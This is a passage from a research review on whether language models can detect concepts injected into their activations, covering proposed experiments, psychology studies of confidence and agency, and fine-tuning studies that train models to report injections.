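| −2 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| 0 | 4,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| +2 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| +4 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Only the location of the peak matters here. Its height may change for many reasons, since the gate also responds to ordinary negation. This adds an internal measurement to the design that crosses expectation with injection. The experimenter has to confirm that the cleaning conversation raises "dust" activity at the position where the model answers, and along the directions that the carriers read. If it does not, both devices would produce the same curve.

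If the peak stays at zero, the next step is to find the prediction and change it. One could hold the activations at the answer position fixed at layer 37 and, in the layers above, replace the cleaning text's stored keys and values with those from a tax-law text of equal length. A change in the gate would mean that the later layers take the prediction from earlier positions. If the gate did not change, the prediction might already be in the residual stream at the answer position. One could then train a probe on ordinary text to read the expected "dust" activity there, and alter only the direction the probe finds.

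### Does any part represent the state as the model's own?

No feature found in the circuit so far clearly represents that a concept is active in the model without a reason. The top gate responds to an upcoming "no" in anyone's text, and the known carriers respond to topics and turns of phrase. This is weak evidence that no such feature exists, because the labels come from web text, where it would have little to respond to.

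A better place to look may be the representations that a model can put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces a tool for this, the Jacobian lens. For each layer it computes the matrix

J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

over many positions and a thousand texts. The matrix estimates how a small change in that layer alters the top of the network, now or later in the text. Applying it to an activation gives a list of words that the activation generally disposes the model to say. In Claude models, the lens finds concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the reply.

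Post-training seems to give these representations the assistant's point of view. When researchers prefilled a model's reply with text that went against its preferences, the lens showed "BUT". When the model failed to suppress a thought it had been told not to have, the lens showed "damn". These are the most suggestive signs so far of self-monitoring inside a network. However, "BUT" could be a reaction to disagreeable text, whoever wrote it. "Damn" is harder to explain this way, because the unwanted thought need not appear in the text.

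An experimenter could use the lens on an injected run and look between the injection and the gates for words such as "unexpected" or "inserted" beside the name of the concept. To count as a representation of the model's own state, the activity behind such words would have to do more than accompany a report:

- Removing it should stop the report while the concept itself stays active.
- Copying it into a normal run should produce a report about the model itself, but no report about another model when the question concerns that one.
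- It should also mark a concept as called for when the conversation explains it, and as uncalled for when nothing does.

The same copying test would work for Gemma's gates. If lowering them raised yes answers equally for questions about "you" and about another model, the gates would not distinguish the model's own state from another model's.

A monitor should also be able to read states that arise without an injection. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* tests this in small models trained to report the activity of one of their own neurons. Success only on values that the researchers insert suggests anomaly detection, while success only on natural values suggests that the model infers them from the text. Ordinary training mostly produced models that succeeded only on natural values. Adding inserted values to the training produced models that did well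 on both. In those models, disabling the heads most important for natural values harmed reports of inserted values more than disabling the heads most important for inserted values harmed reports of natural ones. In Gemma, one could reset the carriers and ask about a natural state that the text does not reveal, such as which of two equally suitable words the model was about to write.

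## Test for a judgment about the state, not just a reaction to it

People usually report more confidence in an answer when they are right. This suggests that they monitor their own decisions, but their confidence could also come from the same signal that produced the answer. Psychologists have developed study designs to tell these possibilities apart, and Singh and colleagues recommend similar ones for language models.

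### First-order and second-order confidence

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, compare models of a simple decision. Dots on a screen move left or right, and the viewer's brain receives a noisy signal, X, which averages −1 for leftward and +1 for rightward movement, with a standard deviation of 1. The viewer answers "right" if X is above zero, and is correct 84% of the time.

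In the first-order model, confidence depends on the same X:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−2|X|))

Suppose the dots move right but X is −0.5. The viewer answers "left" with 73% confidence. Confidence can never fall below 50%, because the viewer would have given the other answer if the signal had favoured it.

In the second-order model, the viewer judges the answer using another signal, Y, which is correlated with X but not identical to it. The viewer no longer has X, but knows Y and the answer, and combines them:

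P(direction | Y, answer) ∝ P(Y | direction) × P(answer | Y, direction)

Suppose that Y is as noisy as X, that the noise in the two has a correlation of 0.6, and that Y is +1.5 on the trial above. Y alone would give "left" a probability of 5%. But the viewer answered "left", which is some evidence that X pointed left, and this raises the probability to 20%. The viewer now thinks the answer was probably wrong. Over many trials, the formulas give these results:

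| | First-order | Second-order |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 84% | 84% |
| Average confidence when right | 87% | 88% |
| Average confidence when wrong | 71% | 63% |
| Errors with confidence below 50% | 0% | 30% |

However, a system can notice its own errors without second-order judgment. Fleming and Daw also describe a model in which the viewer can notice errors because it receives more evidence after answering. A language model receives such evidence whenever it reads its own output, as Opus 4.1 did when it wrote "amphitheaters" and then changed its answer.

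Only the second-order model predicts that giving an answer will change confidence, because the answer is evidence about X. It predicts that people who answer before rating their confidence will be less confident overall, but better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. In an anagram experiment by Siedlecka and co-workers, people who answered first were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their confidence was not significantly lower. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports the improvement in two experiments and the drop in confidence in one.

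Second-order confidence need not involve a sense of self. Fleming and Daw point out that the calculation is the same as for judging someone else's answer. It requires a judgment about a decision, but the decision doesn't have to be marked as one's own.

### Judgments of agency may be first-order

Researchers developed comparator models partly to explain the sense of agency, so it matters which kind of judgment people make when they say they controlled a movement. Constant, Salomon and colleagues (2022) tested this with 40 people in *Judgments of agency are affected by sensory noise without recruiting metacognitive processing*. Participants bent and straightened their right index finger out of sight while a virtual hand on a screen copied the movement, either immediately or 70, 100 or 200 milliseconds late. They then rated their control over the virtual hand from 1 to 6. To add noise without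 changing the delay, the researchers showed the virtual hand in dim light on half of the trials.

In a second task, the same people made two movements, one of them with a delayed copy. They chose the movement they had felt more control over and rated their confidence in the choice. They chose correctly about 10 percentage points less often in dim light, which confirms that the dimming added noise.

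Ratings of control fell as the delay grew, but less steeply in dim light. A delay of 200 milliseconds lowered them by about 2.0 points with the bright display and 1.2 with the dim one. Participants may have been allowing for the poor view, or they may simply have used the rating scale differently for the two displays. Constant and colleagues compared a model of each possibility:

second-order: the rating depends on Φ((x − c) / σ)

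first-order: the rating depends on x − c

Here x is the perceived delay, c is the delay at which the person decides something is wrong, and Φ turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability. Only the second-order model requires the person to estimate σ, the noise in their own perception. The first-order model instead assumes that people stretch the rating scale to fit the range of delays they perceive with each display.

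The first-order model fitted the ratings of control better for 38 of the 40 participants. For confidence ratings, the second-order model fitted better for 24 participants and the first-order model for 13, while neither was clearly better for the other three. Constant and colleagues conclude that people can judge their agency without metacognition, which they define narrowly as monitoring the uncertainty of one's own processing.

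The evidence for this conclusion has some weaknesses. The researchers did not preregister the model comparison, and participants could see which display they were looking at. When the researchers pooled all the ratings, the first-order model's best fit also had the same noise for both displays, 0.16 to two decimal places. With equal noise, the model predicts nearly the same ratings for both displays, so it barely reproduces the difference in slope. It may have done better in the comparison mainly because it spaces the six ratings differently. The contrast with confidence is still suggestive, because the same people judged the same virtual hand.

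A model's report of an injection is more like a rating of control than a rating of confidence. Even if the report is only a reaction to an error signal, the model might be able to judge how reliable that reaction was. Experimenters should therefore ask the model to report any injection and to rate its confidence in that report.

### Ask the model how sure it is

The design carries over to a network as follows:

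1. Inject a concept on half of the trials, remove the vector, and ask whether there was an injection. Record the one-word answer and the log-odds of yes, L.
2. Ask how likely the answer is to be right, on a scale from 1 to 6. Record the probabilities of all six numbers, because a model may nearly always write the same one.
3. On half of the trials with an injection and half of those without, add noise to the activations, using a different random vector at each position where an injection could occur.
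4. Compare the model's confidence on noisy and quiet trials that have the same answer and nearly the same L.

The prompt is identical on noisy and quiet trials, so the text does not reveal the noise the way the dim display did. Purely random vectors may have little effect, since models mostly fail to report them. Random mixtures of many unrelated concept vectors would probably disturb the answer more. The noise should be strong enough to reduce accuracy noticeably, for example from 85% to 75%.

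Suppose the model's signal is 2 units past its threshold for answering yes, and L depends only on this distance. By the second-order formula, confidence should be Φ(2/1) = 98% if the noise is 1 unit and Φ(2/2) = 84% if it is 2 units. If confidence is only another reading of the same signal, it should be the same in both cases.

This comparison is informative only if noisy trials are less accurate than quiet trials with the same L. A precision-weighted comparator may already have adjusted L for the lower reliability of noisy trials, in which case a good judge would have no reason to lower its confidence further.

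| Measurement | Fixed alarm | Comparator | Self-monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence on noisy trials that have the same L but lower accuracy | Unchanged | Unchanged | Lower |
| Confidence after a wrong answer, without new evidence | At least 50% | At least 50% | Sometimes below 50% |
| Telling right answers from wrong ones | No better than L allows | No better than L allows | Better than L allows |

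The experimenter should also show the transcript to a copy of the model that received no injection and ask the copy how likely the answer is to be right. If the copy's ratings predict errors as well as the first model's do, the first model's confidence could have come from the text.

A model that passed would have information about the reliability of its report that the report did not use. This would be evidence against a bare comparator. But a comparator with a separate estimate of its own reliability could also pass, so we would still need the questions about whose state it is. Failure would be weaker evidence, because the model might have the information but be unable to express it as a number. Published injection experiments mostly record the model's report and not its confidence in that report, so this test is largely untried.

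### Teach the model to detect injections

Researchers can also train a model to report injections and then see what else it has learned to do.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven open models with 500 concepts and tested them on 121 new ones. The training adjusted only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, reported 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9% before training, and named 71.2% of the concepts. Llama 3 8B reported only 43.3% of injections. None of the models reported an injection on the main control trials, though Gemma 2 9B did so on 4–6% of trials in a separate check of different injection positions.

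The researchers expected detection to be learnable because, under simple statistical assumptions, the best detector for a known vector v is a short formula:

s = vᵀΣ⁻¹(h' − m)

Here m is again the activation expected from the prompt, and Σ describes how activations normally vary. The formula describes a comparator that measures its error along one direction. It predicts a steep rise in detection with injection strength, and Gemma's detection rate rose from 0% at a strength of 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2. This result does not show that the trained model subtracts an expectation, because a fixed alarm, with a constant in place of m, would produce the same rise.

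The detector was highly sensitive to a vector's direction. Fonseca Rivera and Africa made vectors for the same concepts by other methods and gave them all the same length. Gemma reported 64–96% of injections when the new vectors pointed in roughly the same direction as the training vectors (cosine similarity of about 0.7 or more), but only 1–9% when the similarity was below 0.3. They therefore call it a geometric detector rather than a generic anomaly detector. However, the training data also included injections of random vectors, for which the correct answer was that nothing had been injected. This taught the models to deny one kind of real interference, which probably helped make the detector so selective.

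Inside Gemma, the effects of different concept vectors gradually turned towards one shared direction, with their average cosine similarity to it rising from about 0.2 at layer 28 to 0.75 at layer 41. For "anger", the final change strongly favoured "Yes" over "No". The researchers also fitted a formula that predicts the final change from the injected vector. When they added the predicted change directly at layer 41, the probability of a report was 0.503, compared with 0.502 for a normal injection. Adding the original vector there gave only 0.326. So the training seems to have built a path from the disturbance to the answer that need not pass through any representation of the disturbance as the model's own state.

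### Does the model use what it reports?

A model that monitored its state might discount an injected concept when answering a question. To test this, Fonseca Rivera and Africa gave five of the models 150 factual questions while injecting a vector for a specific wrong answer. After training, all five gave that wrong answer more often. The increase ranged from 4 percentage points in Qwen 2.5 7B to 25 in Gemma.

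This does not mean that detecting an injection makes a model easier to steer. Strong injections often made the untrained models produce nonsense, which did not count as the targeted wrong answer. At the highest strength, 55% of the untrained Qwen 2.5 32B's replies were incoherent. Training also damaged other abilities, and Gemma's score on a set of school maths problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. But there is no sign that any of these models used the information to protect its answers.

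The damage matters for transfer tests too, because a model that has got worse at many tasks may fail a new one for that reason alone. Applying the adapter at 90% of its strength raised Gemma's maths score to 33.2% without reducing detection. An experimenter could therefore run the transfer tests at several adapter strengths.

### Training on tasks that a bias cannot solve

In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to pick the altered sentence out of ten, with the injection layer varied at random. Average accuracy across layers and strengths rose from 9.6%, about chance, to 60.6% for the 1-billion model, from 14.4% to 34.7% for the 3-billion model, and from 16.8% to 28.3% for the 8-billion model.

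What the smallest model learned depended on the vectors used in training. After training on random vectors, it located only 14.9% of concept injections, so practice at noticing arbitrary disturbances evidently did not teach it to detect unusual activity in general. Injecting at the same layer throughout training also worked less well, with an accuracy of 28.2%.

The researchers then had the models pick the stronger of two injections, which they had not been trained to do. One version of the smallest model, which had also been trained to name the injected concept, improved from 30.2% to 52.2%. Chance is 50%, so on average the trained model did little better than guessing, though the researchers present the improvement as transfer. Always choosing the same position would not explain the initial 30.2%, because each pair appeared twice with the strengths swapped, so that strategy would score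 50%. The untrained model must have tended to choose the weaker injection, unless broken outputs counted as errors.

Although its average was lower, the trained model scored 100% at its best combination of layer and strengths, compared with 49.9% before training. But a comparator alone could do as well.

### What should carry over

Transfer tests would be more informative if they didn't use steering vectors. If training has taught the model to detect anomalies in general, it should also react when a strange prompt disturbs its activity. A model that has learned to monitor itself should become better at reporting its ordinary, unaltered states.

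| Test after training | Direction detector | General anomaly sensor | Self-monitor | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New concepts, with vectors made in the same way | Detects them | Detects them | Detects them | 43–96% detected, depending on the model |
| Vectors for the same concepts that point in very different directions | Misses them | Detects them | Detects them if they change a state it can read | 1–9% detected in Gemma |
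| Strange prompt, no injection | Silent unless the prompt raises activity in a trained direction | Reports an injection | Can say that its state is unusual, but may not know why | Not reported in either training study |
| Ordinary states | No improvement | No improvement | Improves | Little evidence |

The first two results fit a direction detector best. Fonseca Rivera and Africa used misleading text only together with an injection. When they gave Gemma one concept as the topic in a system message and injected another, it named the injected one 70% of the time. They do not report trials with strange text and no injection. Hahami and colleagues list ambiguous prompts and anomalous reasoning among the situations still to be tested.

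To test reports of ordinary states, an experimenter needs states whose correct description is known but cannot be guessed from the text. Singh and colleagues describe a method by Plunkett and co-workers that could supply them. Researchers train a model to make choices using randomly generated weights for how much each feature of an option should count, then ask it to report those weights. Models can do this accurately, though they may be drawing on stored knowledge about themselves rather than observing the decision as they make it. An experimenter could give two copies of a model the same weights, train only one to detect injections, and see whether that copy reports the weights more accurately.

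Related evidence so far is not encouraging for a general monitor. In Macar and colleagues' study, the trained vector that improved Gemma's reports of injections made the model worse at recognising prefilled replies. Conversely, most of the small models that learned to report natural values of one of their neurons failed when researchers inserted the values.

Practice at describing internal states could also improve a model's results by making it more willing to answer such questions or better at following their format. To control for this, the experimenter should train another copy on the same prompts and injections with the correct answers shuffled. Only an advantage over that copy would suggest that learning to detect injections had improved the model's access to its ordinary states.
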